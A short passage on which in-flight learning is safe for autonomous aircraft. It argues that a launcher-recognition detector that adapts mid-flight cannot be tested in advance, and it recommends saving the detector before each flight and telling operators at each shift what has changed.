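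Some adjustments are safe to make in flight. An aircraft can update its estimate of the wind to plan better, for example, because testers can set limits on the estimate and check the planner's behaviour across the whole range. They can't do this for a detector that changes how it recognises launchers as it flies. If a service allows such learning anyway, it should save a copy of the detector before each flight so that the unit can restore it, and the station should show operators at the start of a shift what has changed since their last one.
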